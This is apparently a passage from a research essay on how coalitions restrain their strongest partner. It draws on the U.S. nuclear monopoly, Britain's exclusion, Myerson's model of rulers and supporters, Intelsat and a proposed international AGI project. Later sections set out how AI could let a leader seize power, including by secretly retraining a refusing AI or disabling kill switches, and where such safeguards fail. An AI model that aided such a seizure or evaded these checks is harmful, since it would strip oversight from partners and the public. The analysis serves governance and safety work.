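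In both the experiments and the historical record, shifts in power endangered settlements, and a shared victory did not guarantee later restraint. But many players in the laboratory fought at the first opportunity, while coalitions of states often stayed at peace for decades, and 14 of the 26 coalitions never had a war between members in the period studied. The states could talk and make treaties, and they still had outsiders to worry about.

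A coalition that had disarmed everyone else would have no outsiders left to fear, like the players in the laboratory, but its members could still talk and make agreements as states do. Defeated opponents couldn't return in either the Munich contest or Tingley's game, so these experiments can't show whether a common enemy would have kept the players at peace. An experiment could test this by letting the loser return at different strengths.

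## The American nuclear monopoly and the promise to Britain

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It had built them with British help, and President Franklin Roosevelt had promised Winston Churchill that the two countries would keep working together after the war. A year after the war ended, the United States stopped sharing its nuclear knowledge with Britain. Yet it never used its monopoly to impose its will on the rest of the world.

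### What Roosevelt and Churchill signed

British scientists were among the first to explore the military uses of atomic energy, in 1940 and 1941. Britain then agreed to help the American project and to concentrate its own efforts on radar and jet engines. According to Truman's memoir instalment *Control of Atomic Weapons*, Clement Attlee, who became prime minister in July 1945, later insisted that Britain had agreed because it expected free access to whatever the Americans learned.

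Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. It was the third time they had agreed to share atomic research, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). These are its main terms, from Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943):

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else, or give third parties information about it, without the other's consent.
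- The American president would decide what share of any postwar commercial advantages was fair to Britain.
- A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work.

Scientists working on the same part of the project could exchange information fully. The committee would approve exchanges about the design and operation of large plants case by case, if they helped to finish the bomb quickly. This was the knowledge Britain would most need afterwards, because all the large plants were in America.

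The Hyde Park aide-mémoire, a short record of a conversation at Roosevelt's home in September 1944, was much more generous. It provided for full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" to continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. When Roosevelt died seven months later, the officials responsible for the project had no authenticated copy, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask Britain for one. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the document with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, and a trusted officer took it to Stimson by air.

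### How the promise came apart

In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". They soon disagreed about what it meant. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium and asked for help. American negotiators disliked putting such plants in a country so exposed to attack. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department history, explains that they also feared having to register a new agreement with the United Nations, which could upset the talks on international control.

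Truman told Attlee in April 1946 that he would not have signed the memorandum if anyone had told him it covered plants. He was right that the Quebec Agreement did not oblige him to supply plant designs after the war, but his account of the exchange omits the Hyde Park agreement, whose wording favoured Britain. Attlee also asked King to take a strong line. King declined, and the Canadian embassy wrote only that Canada had always given the Americans full information. Acheson (1946) forwarded the embassy's letter in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*.

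Congress then settled the matter with the McMahon Act, the work of Senator Brien McMahon, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act barred any exchange of information on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed (Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946). Anyone who passed on restricted data to give a foreign country an advantage risked 20 years in prison. Treaties approved by the Senate and agreements "hereafter approved by the Congress" could override these rules, but the two wartime agreements had neither form of approval and so could not.

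The British diplomat Roger Makins looked for a way round the Act early in 1947. He suggested that it might cover only what the Americans had learned since it passed, arguing that they had owed Britain everything they learned before then. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, saw no legal basis for this, according to his *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Under Secretary of State (Acheson)*. Makins also asked for help with a dozen or so specific technical obstacles, each of which might delay British or Canadian work by six months or more.

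### A promise that almost nobody knew about

Churchill told the House of Commons in April 1954 that the Quebec Agreement had been too secret to reveal to Parliament, so the question of ratification "did not arise here or in the United States". In the same exchange, Attlee recalled that even the War Cabinet had heard only that some agreement existed, and Churchill broadly accepted this (Hansard, 1954).

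Officials in Washington knew just as little. At a White House meeting in April 1947, Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, said he knew of no agreement, and Truman said he had made none that lasted beyond the war. David Lilienthal, who chaired the new Atomic Energy Commission, told them about the Quebec Agreement. The others dropped the subject, as Lilienthal noted in *Memorandum by the Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Leahy had more reason than most to know of an agreement. A handwritten note on Britain's copy of the Hyde Park aide-mémoire records that he received a copy in 1944 to pass to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's adviser.

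Churchill believed that disclosing the Quebec Agreement would have saved the partnership. He showed it to McMahon in January 1952, and by Churchill's account in Hansard (1954), McMahon replied that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen it. Attlee answered that he could hardly have guessed that Truman's administration had not told its own supporters about the agreement, and that it was not his place to inform McMahon. Attlee's colleague Herbert Morrison objected that publishing a secret agreement would have meant breaking faith with the Americans.

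McMahon said publicly in 1952 that his committee had not known of the wartime agreements when it drafted the law. It is much less certain what the committee would have done had it known. Churchill was reporting a private remark by McMahon, who had since died, and he wanted to show that the failure was not his own fault. The Office of the Historian documents that two other senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, pressed strongly to end Britain's veto over the use of the bomb after they learned of the agreement. If Congress had learned of it in 1946, it might well have kept some exchange of information but removed the veto.

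### Britain's uranium

By 1946 Britain had already made its main contribution, and the Americans could run the project without British help. A country that invests in a partner's project before getting anything back can be shut out once its help is no longer needed, even if the strongest partner doesn't want to dominate anyone. A new president, a cautious negotiating team and a legislature worried about spies were enough to deny Britain the cooperation it had been promised.

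Britain still had uranium that the Americans needed. The two countries bought ore jointly, and from July 1946 they divided new supplies equally. British plants were not ready to use the ore, so Britain's share piled up while the American programme ran short. By late 1947 Britain had about 3,200 tons.

Robert Lovett, who had succeeded Acheson, wanted both the ore and an end to the British veto. Vandenberg said that if the talks failed, he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*. That aid was the Marshall Plan, on which Britain's economy would depend. British negotiators arrived with instructions not to ship any of the stockpile, but they went home midway through the talks and returned ready to agree.

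The *modus vivendi* of January 1948, an informal arrangement that needed no Senate vote, ended the Quebec Agreement and the veto it contained. The United States got all the uranium produced in the Belgian Congo for two years and access to most of Britain's stockpile. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told Congress that even this exchange favoured the Americans: "We stand to learn more than we give."

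Britain could have punished the United States by withholding its uranium, but a shortage of American bombs would have hurt Britain too. Lovett told the British that no part of the Western world could feel secure if American bomb production suffered. Britain relied on the United States for both money and protection, so it was in no position to retaliate.

British officials disagreed about whether the United States had broken its promises. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told the American ambassador, Douglas, in 1947 that people in London felt the United States had not kept to the arrangements (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*). But by 1953 Makins, then ambassador in Washington, thought it obvious that wartime agreements were only for wartime. He said so privately to MacArthur, a State Department official, who recorded it in *Memorandum of Conversation,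 by the Counselor of the Department of State (MacArthur)*. The Hyde Park text plainly contradicts Makins, but his view shows how little weight even British officials gave that agreement by then.

### What brought cooperation back

Attlee's ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb, and Britain tested one off Australia in October 1952. *Sharing Atom Secrets*, a press report from that month archived in Papers Past, called it almost certain that the United States would now change its law, but full cooperation on weapons took almost six more years.

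Congress eased its limits on sharing atomic information gradually. Its *Public Law 235* (1951) permitted the release of some restricted data to other countries, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 still barred any exchange outside its listed exceptions (CIA, *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended*). Churchill meanwhile planned a history of the joint work to persuade Congress that it had acted in ignorance, according to the University of Toronto Libraries' *December 1953-January 1954*.

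In 1957 Britain tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Congress amended the law in 1958 to allow the exchange of weapons information with allies that had made "substantial progress" on weapons of their own, a condition only Britain met. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July, and this time Congress could review the terms before they took effect.

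The effects of British success and American fear are hard to separate. Neither the Soviet bomb of 1949 nor the British bomb of 1952 was enough to restore cooperation. But the wording of the 1958 amendment suggests that Britain's own programme mattered a great deal. Britain regained access to American secrets once it had shown that it could manage without them and had something to offer in return.

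### Four years alone with the bomb

If the United States was willing to shut out its closest ally, why did it not use the bomb to dominate its enemies? One reason is that it had very few bombs. The official figures, in a copy of Department of Energy data, are:

| Year | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear weapons | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 |

In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, when there was material for one or two, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. By the official figures, the stockpile passed 123 during 1949, the year the monopoly ended, and 466 in 1952. Lilienthal warned Truman in 1947 that many of the weapons were of untested types. Few outsiders knew how weak the arsenal was. In a 1949 speech described in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), even McMahon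 complained that he could not tell the public whether the country had five bombs, 50 or 500.

A war would also have caused heavy losses. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself defeat the Soviet Union. Stalin could have responded by invading Western Europe. According to the lecture text *Sword and Shield*, he had cut his army from 12 million to a little over 3 million by 1947, but the Americans had only about 1.5 million. The United States could do terrible damage, but it could not control the rest of the world, so it never had a decisive strategic advantage in the sense used here.

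The monopoly did not give the United States its way even in smaller disputes. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though none could carry an atomic bomb. Stalin kept the blockade in place until May 1949.

### The case for striking first

A state about to lose a monopoly has an obvious reason to attack while it still has one. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, Churchill and others argued that the West should deal with Stalin before he grew stronger, as it should have done with Hitler. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, which reports their argument, suggests that Americans rejected it mainly because of a strong moral aversion to starting wars. The historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread among military planners, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against the national ideal of never striking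 first.

Moral restraint is a plausible explanation if it means reluctance to start a war, since Americans had shown much less reluctance to bomb cities once they were at war. This reluctance also seems to have outlasted the shortage of bombs. By the end of 1950 the United States had 299, and the Soviet Union had only a handful. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed a war to compel peace in August 1950, the government disowned the speech. The air force suspended a general, Orvil Anderson, who made similar remarks a few days later.

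American leaders also thought they had time. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the first Soviet test came the following month. A Washington newspaper, quoted in the Wilson Center's *TASS Digest*, wrote that most scientists expected the Soviets to succeed eventually and that Truman did not deny it. But a government that expects to keep its monopoly for four more years feels little pressure to fight now. Hidden progress like the Soviets' can prevent a preventive war because the rival does not notice it.

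Losing the monopoly also hurt the United States less than it might have feared, because it kept a large lead. The two-period model from earlier shows why the lead mattered. Suppose the present is worth 1 and the future 10, war destroys 30% of everything, and the American chance of winning will fall from 70% to 60%. Fighting today is worth 5.39 to the United States. Waiting is worth at most 5.2 if the Soviet Union can keep everything that later peace saves, but up to 6.7 if the two sides split it evenly. With hundreds of bombs and rich allies, the United States could expect a good share of what peace saved.

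These explanations overlap too much to rank with confidence. The shortage of bombs seems a sufficient explanation until about 1948. After that, the likely losses in a European war and the reluctance to start one were probably the main reasons.

### The offer to give up the monopoly

Truman also offered to give up the monopoly, on conditions. In November 1945 he, Attlee and King called for a United Nations commission to plan the elimination of atomic weapons. The commission was to work in stages, so that success at each would build confidence for the next. Exchanges of scientists and scientific information might come first (Hansard, 1945). When a foreign ministers' meeting in Moscow kept these stages, Vandenberg went to the White House to protest. Truman promised him to release no atomic secrets until a full security system was working, according to Time's *International Safety in a Package*.

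Acheson and Lilienthal then led work on a detailed plan, which the State Department published in March 1946. They doubted that inspectors could police national atomic industries, since a plant built for power might also serve a weapons programme. They proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous operations, from uranium mines to plutonium plants. A government caught running its own mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever its intentions. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so a state that seized the ones on its territory would gain no lasting lead.

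In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, whom Truman had chosen for the task, presented the American proposal. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators and barred the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing it. The Soviet Union replied with its own plan.

| | What the United States would give up | What the Soviet Union would give up | Who would punish cheating |
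|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal report | Information in stages, with its bombs late in the process | Control of its mines and plants as the authority took over | Other states, after warning of a seizure |
| Baruch Plan | Its bombs, once controls and punishments were working | Control of its mines and plants, and its chance of a bomb, before then | The United Nations, with no veto |
| Soviet proposal | All its bombs within three months of ratification | The right to build bombs | The Security Council, with the veto |

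The American and Soviet governments each wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, Stalin would have had to open his country to foreign officials and stop his own programme while the Americans still had their bombs. A body with a majority of American allies would have decided whether he was complying. Under the Soviet plan, Truman would have had to destroy his bombs before he had any reliable way to check what Stalin was doing.

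Changing the order of these steps would not have solved the whole problem. Even after destroying its last bomb, the United States would have known how to make another and the Soviet Union would not, so the Americans could have rearmed much sooner if the agreement broke down. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and had little reason to stop it on those terms. He might have refused any terms, since he seems to have wanted a bomb of his own, but Baruch's proposal did little to test this. In December 1946 the commission endorsed the proposal's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining.

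Britain had also prepared for the talks to fail. According to DFAT's *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers*, Attlee told other Commonwealth leaders in 1946 that he was sceptical of control by international inspectors, and then had Lord Portal describe the British atomic project to them. The collapse of the talks also hurt Britain because Truman had cited them as a reason not to help with British plants, and the McMahon Act made sharing industrial information depend on safeguards that the talks never produced.

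### How far the case carries over

Having atomic bombs did not help the United States make more of them. Its arsenal grew only as fast as its plants could produce plutonium and uranium, so for most of the monopoly it had too few weapons to be tempted to exploit its advantage. AI that speeds up AI research could widen its owner's lead without such a delay, and a developer with enough computing power could run many copies of a new system at once. Because nobody knows what Truman would have done with 500 bombs in 1946, the restraint of 1945 to 1949 is weak evidence about how a leader whose advantage grows quickly would behave.

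Britain, the excluded ally, and the Soviet Union, the main rival, were also able to build their own bombs. The Soviet Union needed four years, with help from spies, and Britain needed seven. Even a small arsenal was worth having, because a few bombs can deter an opponent with hundreds. A partner shut out of an AI project might get no such protection from a system several years behind the leader's, in which case it could not make up for its exclusion as Britain did with its 1952 test.

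Atomic energy also brought its owners much less wealth than they had expected. In the Quebec Agreement, Churchill left Britain's share of the commercial advantages to the American president's sense of fairness. He could still defend this in 1954, when there was little commercial profit to divide. A country that accepted a similar clause in an AI agreement could sign away a large part of its future income. The prospect of that income would also give the leading country a stronger motive to shut out its partners than the United States had in 1946.

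The failure of the promise to Britain applies to AI better than American restraint does, because it didn't depend on these features of the bomb. A partner in an AI project could also contribute its best people early, rely on a private understanding between two leaders, and find a few years later that one leader was gone and the other country's legislature had never heard of the agreement. Its position would probably be worse than Britain's if it had nothing comparable to uranium to bargain with.

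## Institutions that restrain the strongest partner

Roosevelt's promise to Britain depended on the goodwill of whoever governed the United States after him. Weaker partners can ask for more than a promise by seeking institutional binding, in which an institution changes what the strong partner is able to do or gives others the means to punish it.

The earlier example of a rising power shows roughly how much an institution has to achieve. To prevent an attack, B had to promise A about 45 units of a future prize worth 100, which left B with 55. With an 80% chance of winning a later war, B could get 72 by force, even after the losses of war, so it would gain 17 by breaking the promise. An institution could remove that gain by lowering B's chance of winning to 61%, perhaps by placing some of B's machines on A's territory. It could also remove the gain by getting other countries to cut off trade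 worth more than 17 to B if B broke the promise.

### The bargain after a victory

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, argued that the winners of great wars have increasingly chosen to accept limits on their own power. Victory gives the leading state new power over the others, and it can dominate them, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or try to build a lasting order that they accept. Building such an order gives up some immediate gains for larger ones later, but weaker states will cooperate only if they stop fearing domination or abandonment.

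The leading state offers to limit how it uses its power if other states join institutions that tie them to arrangements it likes. In Ikenberry's view, a wider gap in power makes this trade easier because the leader has more to offer and weaker states have more reason to fear it.

The limits also have to be believable, and Ikenberry argues that open domestic politics helps make them so. Foreign governments can watch a democracy make its decisions and argue their case during the process. He also thinks that institutions linking democracies are harder to undo. Stable orders, he writes, have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions" (quoted in Roland's 2003 review of the book). A state that loses a dispute in such an order loses only that dispute, much as a party that loses an election can run again.

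Ikenberry's three main cases differ in how far the leading state got:

- **1815.** Britain led the settlement after Napoleon. A proposed general guarantee of security failed, mainly because the monarchies involved could not make binding commitments. Tsar Alexander's foreign policy was too personal and erratic for anyone to rely on.
- **1919.** Most of the leading Western powers were democracies, and President Woodrow Wilson had ambitious plans for new institutions. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach and blames its failure largely on Wilson's stubbornness and poor use of American power.
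- **1945.** The United States had a much larger lead and mostly democratic partners. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, NATO, the Bretton Woods economic institutions and a security treaty with Japan. It tried to keep its own hands as free as possible but still accepted some limits.

Three cases cannot separate the effect of democracy from that of a large lead, since both were strongest in 1945. The failure of 1919 is also a bigger problem for the theory than Ikenberry allows. Open politics lets partners see how firm a commitment is, but it also gives more people the chance to end it. The US Senate kept the country out of Wilson's League of Nations, and Congress later cut Britain off from atomic information.

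Realists, who think power explains most of what states do, say institutions reflect the interests of the strong and last only as long as the strong find them useful. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account of restraint by victors but doubted that bodies such as NATO and the World Trade Organization effectively limit a dominant state. Ikenberry's best reply is NATO's survival after the Cold War. This is good evidence that the members valued NATO but weaker evidence that it restrained the United States, because an institution that places few limits on its strongest member can also last a long time.

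Glaser (2019) makes a different criticism of the idea of a liberal international order, that it concerns only relations among the order's members. A coalition could fully restrain how its strongest partner treats the other members and still endanger everyone outside.

### American commitments in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). He acted on his own authority, through a memorandum that completed a review he had ordered 11 months earlier. The Federal Register published the official text as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026).

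Kagan (2026), in *America vs. the World*, argued that the American-led order had ended because the United States no longer wanted to sustain it, not because it had become too weak to do so. If he is right, this is evidence against both theories, since the institutions failed to restrain their strongest member and a loss of power doesn't explain why it left.

NATO has held up better, at least formally. Ikenberry told Maben (2026), in *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, that the United States can't leave without an act of Congress, though a president can severely weaken the alliance without leaving it. In June 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth opened a six-month review of American forces in Europe, as Scripps News' *Hegseth’s Brussels broadside* (2026) reports. By September the Pentagon had options for withdrawing 25,000 to 40,000 of about 80,000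 troops. Congress had set a minimum of 76,000, but it applied only to money for the fiscal year ending on 30 September, as Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) notes.

The administration also sent every ally a questionnaire asking whether it agreed with Trump's policies. Miller, Edelman and Slocombe, in *Europes crumbling defenses*, interpreted this as an unspoken threat to reduce support for allies that didn't.

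In late November the United States postponed its decision on troops in Europe, probably into 2027, and allies expected a cut of only about 5,000, according to Fakti's *US postpones decision on its troops in Europe until 2027*. According to RFE/RL's *Trump Urges Putin to End Aggression*, Trump said he felt "a little bit differently" because of progress on Greenland, more help over Iran, and allied pledges to spend more on defence and buy 750 F-35 fighters. He didn't mention the minimum set by Congress. The United States also wants to keep using European bases for operations in the Middle East, and several host countries had restricted its aircraft.

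The allies seem to have influenced the size of the cut mainly by offering things the United States wanted. The treaty gave them a place to bargain but didn't fix the number of troops, which fits the realist view fairly well. Still, it mattered who could end each commitment. The president could leave 66 organisations with one signature, while leaving NATO required a vote in another branch of government. A limit that a leader can lift alone restrains that leader little more than a promise would, though the comparison is imperfect because NATO matters more to most Americans than the average UN body.

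Ikenberry now considers a collapse of the wider order more likely than he did in 2018. He told Maben that Congress would have to curb the "executive order presidency" before others trusted the United States again. He also accepts that polarised countries find it harder to make lasting commitments, because partners know that the next election may bring back a government that rejects those commitments. That weakens his original premise, because open politics makes a commitment believable when the main parties support it but lets everyone see how soon it could end if they don't.

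### Supporters who can remove their leader

The allies had some influence because the United States still needed them. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models this kind of dependence. A leader promises to reward followers if they fight for him. Once he has won, he could enjoy his power without rewarding them, and no court will make him keep his promise.

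In Myerson's example, the ruler of an island collects revenue of 90 a year. Challengers arrive at random, on average once every five years if the model's unit of time is a year. A leader with *n* captains defeats a rival with *m* captains with probability *n*¹·⁵/(*n*¹·⁵ + *m*¹·⁵), so a leader with twice as many captains as the rival wins about 74% of the time. Fighting costs each captain 5. When the sides are equal, fighting is worthwhile for a captain only if victory brings an expected 2.5 a year. A leader with 30 captains therefore promises them a total of 75 a year and keeps 15.

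The leader discounts future income by 5% a year. Keeping his promise is worth 100 to him, counting the chance that he will survive later challenges. Paying nobody and keeping the full 90 until the next challenger defeats him is worth 360. He will therefore cheat unless cheating gets him overthrown sooner, and captains who understand this won't fight for him.

What happens next depends on what the captains know and can do.

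| Kind of leader | If he cheats one captain | He can recruit nobody if rivals have more than |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only that captain stops fighting for him | 12 captains |
| With a weak court | All his captains refuse to fight the next challenger | 16 captains |
| With a strong court | His captains turn on him and he falls at once | 38 captains |

A court here is any gathering where supporters learn how the leader has treated the others. Even a supporter's unexplained absence can warn the rest. A supporter who is being paid has no reason to invent a complaint, because it would end his own pay along with everyone else's.

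If each contender chooses the number of captains that suits him best, they all choose 30. Only a leader with a strong court can recruit anyone against a rival with 30 captains. An ambitious leader therefore gains by giving his supporters the power to depose him, since without it they have no reason to believe his promises. Roosevelt's secret promise to Britain was more like an absolute leader's, since hardly anyone knew enough to object when his successors dropped it.

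The court doesn't have to divide everything equally. If the captains ran the island as equals, every new member would be entitled to a full share, so they would admit fewer people. In the example, groups of equals settle on 18 members. A technology coalition that insisted on equal shares might also stay too small to win, which is one argument for giving the strongest partner a larger share.

The members of a weak court can punish their leader only by refusing to fight for him when the next challenger arrives, and that threat means little if no challenger is likely to come. By Myerson's formula, a weak court can support at most 14 captains against an equal force if a challenger arrives every five years, and fewer than two if one arrives every thousand years. A coalition that has defeated all outsiders is close to the second case, so its members have to be able to remove their leader themselves.

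### Machines in place of supporters

Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people could stop a ruler if enough of them refused. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI able to replace soldiers and officials would remove this check. Myerson's model contains the core of the argument. He notes that an absolute leader who could replace any captain at no cost would have no reason to pay any of them.

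The leader doesn't have to replace all his captains with machines before cheating them becomes worthwhile. Suppose he has promised his 30 captains 75 of the 90 in yearly revenue, the last outside rivals have disappeared, and he has machines that obey only him. If he stops paying and defeats the captains' revolt, he keeps everything instead of a sixth, so cheating is worthwhile once his chance of winning exceeds a sixth. By the model's formula, that takes machines as strong as 11 captains. If he had promised the captains only 40% of the revenue, he would need machines as strong as 40. The more of the revenue a leader has promised to others, the smaller the loyal force he needs to profit from cheating them.

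Replacing soldiers with machines might not remove this check entirely, because people would still have to build, repair and supply the machines, and they could refuse as soldiers can. But they might be few enough for a leader to buy off, and AI could eventually do much of their work too. Replacing an army also requires machines that can move and fight, whereas much official work already happens on computers, so officials might lose their leverage years before soldiers do.

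AI systems might also refuse to help with a seizure of power. A draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would constrain the AI's basic instructions so that it could not be loyal to any single country or person. An AI that reliably refused could be a better safeguard than generals, who can be frightened or bribed. But a leader who could secretly retrain it would have an obedient force, so this safeguard is only as reliable as the partners' control over training.

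Rivals may have machines too, and a balance between them would preserve some of the leader's old dependence on supporters. This helps least when one party has a decisive lead, which is when restraint is most needed. The argument that machines reduce this dependence seems right about the direction of the change, but the speed is uncertain. Supporters who want a strong court should ask for it while the leader still needs them.

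### Intelsat

Partner states provide each other with chips, staff, territory and markets, though not usually with soldiers for coups. Forethought's preferred precedent for organising such contributions is Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money to build the system alone, but chose a joint one partly to win prestige in its contest with the Soviet Union. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

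The members voted in proportion to their expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. Its share could not fall below 50.5% however many countries joined, so it could block any decision. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5% on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

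These terms favoured the United States but were temporary. In return for them, it promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, when everyone expected its technological lead to have shrunk. It kept the promise, and the permanent agreement capped its share of the votes at 40%, however much it used the system.

Its share kept falling as other countries used the network more. Goodale, in *The New Cable-TV Act*, put it at 24% of the board's votes in the mid-1980s, and Congress's audit office put it at 19% of the investment (GAO 1996).

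| Date | American share | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 60.1% of votes | Could block anything and decide most matters alone |
| 1973 | At most 40% of votes | Needed partners for a majority |
| Mid-1980s | 24% of board votes | Largest single voter |
| 1996 | 19% of investment | Largest single owner |

The United States also stopped supporting Intelsat's near-monopoly. In November 1984, Reagan (1984) declared that the national interest required separate satellite systems, and promised to consult Intelsat about them. Congress set conditions, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2011), that required any rival system to avoid significant economic harm to Intelsat and required the government to meet its treaty obligations first. An American regulatory order, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reproduces, kept the new systems off the public telephone network to protect Intelsat's main income.

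Intelsat's rules seem to have affected how the United States, its strongest member, changed course, but they didn't prevent the change. Its falling voting share may help explain why the United States changed course, since a country with a quarter of the votes has less reason to defend a monopoly than one with a majority. Commercial pressure probably mattered more. A U.S. Senate report later objected to any competitor keeping the privileges of an intergovernmental body, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

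Intelsat is encouraging evidence that a dominant state will share a valuable technology and later accept a smaller role. It is much weaker evidence about a state that could rule the others by refusing to do so, because control of Intelsat offered influence and profit but nothing close to a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's paper on Intelsat leaves open whether anyone could enforce a member's commitments once that member had such an advantage.

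### Designs for a joint AI project

Several proposals would have the United States build advanced AI with its allies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a partnership between governments and companies, with access to advanced chips as a main reason to join. Belfield notes that for many of the steps in making chips, only one to three companies can do the work, which makes chips a promising source of leverage. Two companies that nobody can currently replace are in the Netherlands and Taiwan. But a threat to withhold chips works only while the strongest partner needs more of them, and Forethought accepts that the United States may one day own enough.

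Forethought tentatively proposed a more detailed design in 2026, with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders a combined 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that obeyed the rules, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

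The voting rules have two weaknesses. First, companies could own shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, countries would hold the other 77%, and the American 52% would be worth 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds. The required consent of the other founders would then be the only check on the United States in major decisions. Second, the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits that requirement.

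The draft also counts enforcement as a major decision, so the United States, with more than a third of the votes, could block any punishment of itself. In 1946, Baruch wanted to abolish that kind of veto. Barring an accused country from voting on its own case would solve the legal problem, but a host country that had already seized the machines might ignore the vote.

For this reason the design also relies on physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, each founder's leaders could shut down data centres with kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. The effect of these safeguards on the bargain is easier to see than whether they would work, which is partly a technical question.

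| Safeguard | If the United States seized the project | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and vetoes | It would have no legal approval | It would not need approval, and could veto any penalty |
| Sites abroad | Its partners would keep half the project's computing power | American companies may own many more chips outside the project |
| Kill switches | Any founder could shut down the seized machines | It might disable the switches first |
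| Divided weights | It would need five other founders to unlock the model | It might already have a working copy, or be able to train another |
| Withheld chips | Its later growth would slow | It might already have enough |

The divided weights are the closest thing to a strong court. Any six founders could unlock the model, so the eight founders other than the United States could keep using it at their own sites. A host that broke the rules would lose the model while its partners kept it. But partners with kill switches could also threaten to stop the project for their own reasons. Requiring two or three founders to act together would make such blackmail harder, but would also slow a legitimate shutdown.

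The safeguards don't have to be perfect if the strongest partner has a large share. A country that values each unit of profit equally and expects 52% of it would gain by trying to seize the project only if its chance of success was above 52%, supposing that failure left it with nothing. If its share were 30%, any chance above 30% would be enough. If its partners would let it back in with a fifth of the profits after a failed attempt, the 52% threshold would drop to 40%. Partners therefore have reason to offer the strongest member a large share and to exclude it if it attempts a seizure, although a host with half the data centres may doubt that they would shut it out.

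Like Intelsat, the project would begin under temporary terms. The draft treaty calls for permanent ones within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. In the 1960s the Europeans were willing to wait because they expected to have more bargaining power later. If AI instead increases the American lead, the other founders would negotiate the permanent terms when the United States needed its partners least. They would do better to settle the shares and the rules for unlocking the model at the start, and to keep those terms until two-thirds of the founders agreed to change them.

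## Norms, reputation and promises made in advance

Many promises between states or firms hold without kill switches or divided model weights, either because the parties expect to need one another again or because breaking the promise would damage a valuable reputation. These restraints take little effort to set up and are already common, but it is doubtful that they would survive if one party gained a decisive strategic advantage.

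### How repetition sustains a promise

Suppose two partners deal with each other every year, and keeping their agreement is worth *c* a year to each. A partner that breaks it gains an extra *g* once. The other then stops cooperating, which leaves the cheat with *d* a year. If a payoff next year counts for a fraction δ of the same payoff now, a partner keeps its promise when

δ(*c* − *d*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *g*.

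The left side is the present value of the cooperation the actor would lose by cheating. With *c* = 10, *d* = 5, *g* = 20 and δ = 0.9, the actor would gain 20 now but lose future cooperation worth 45 today, so it keeps its promise. It does so for any δ of at least 0.8.

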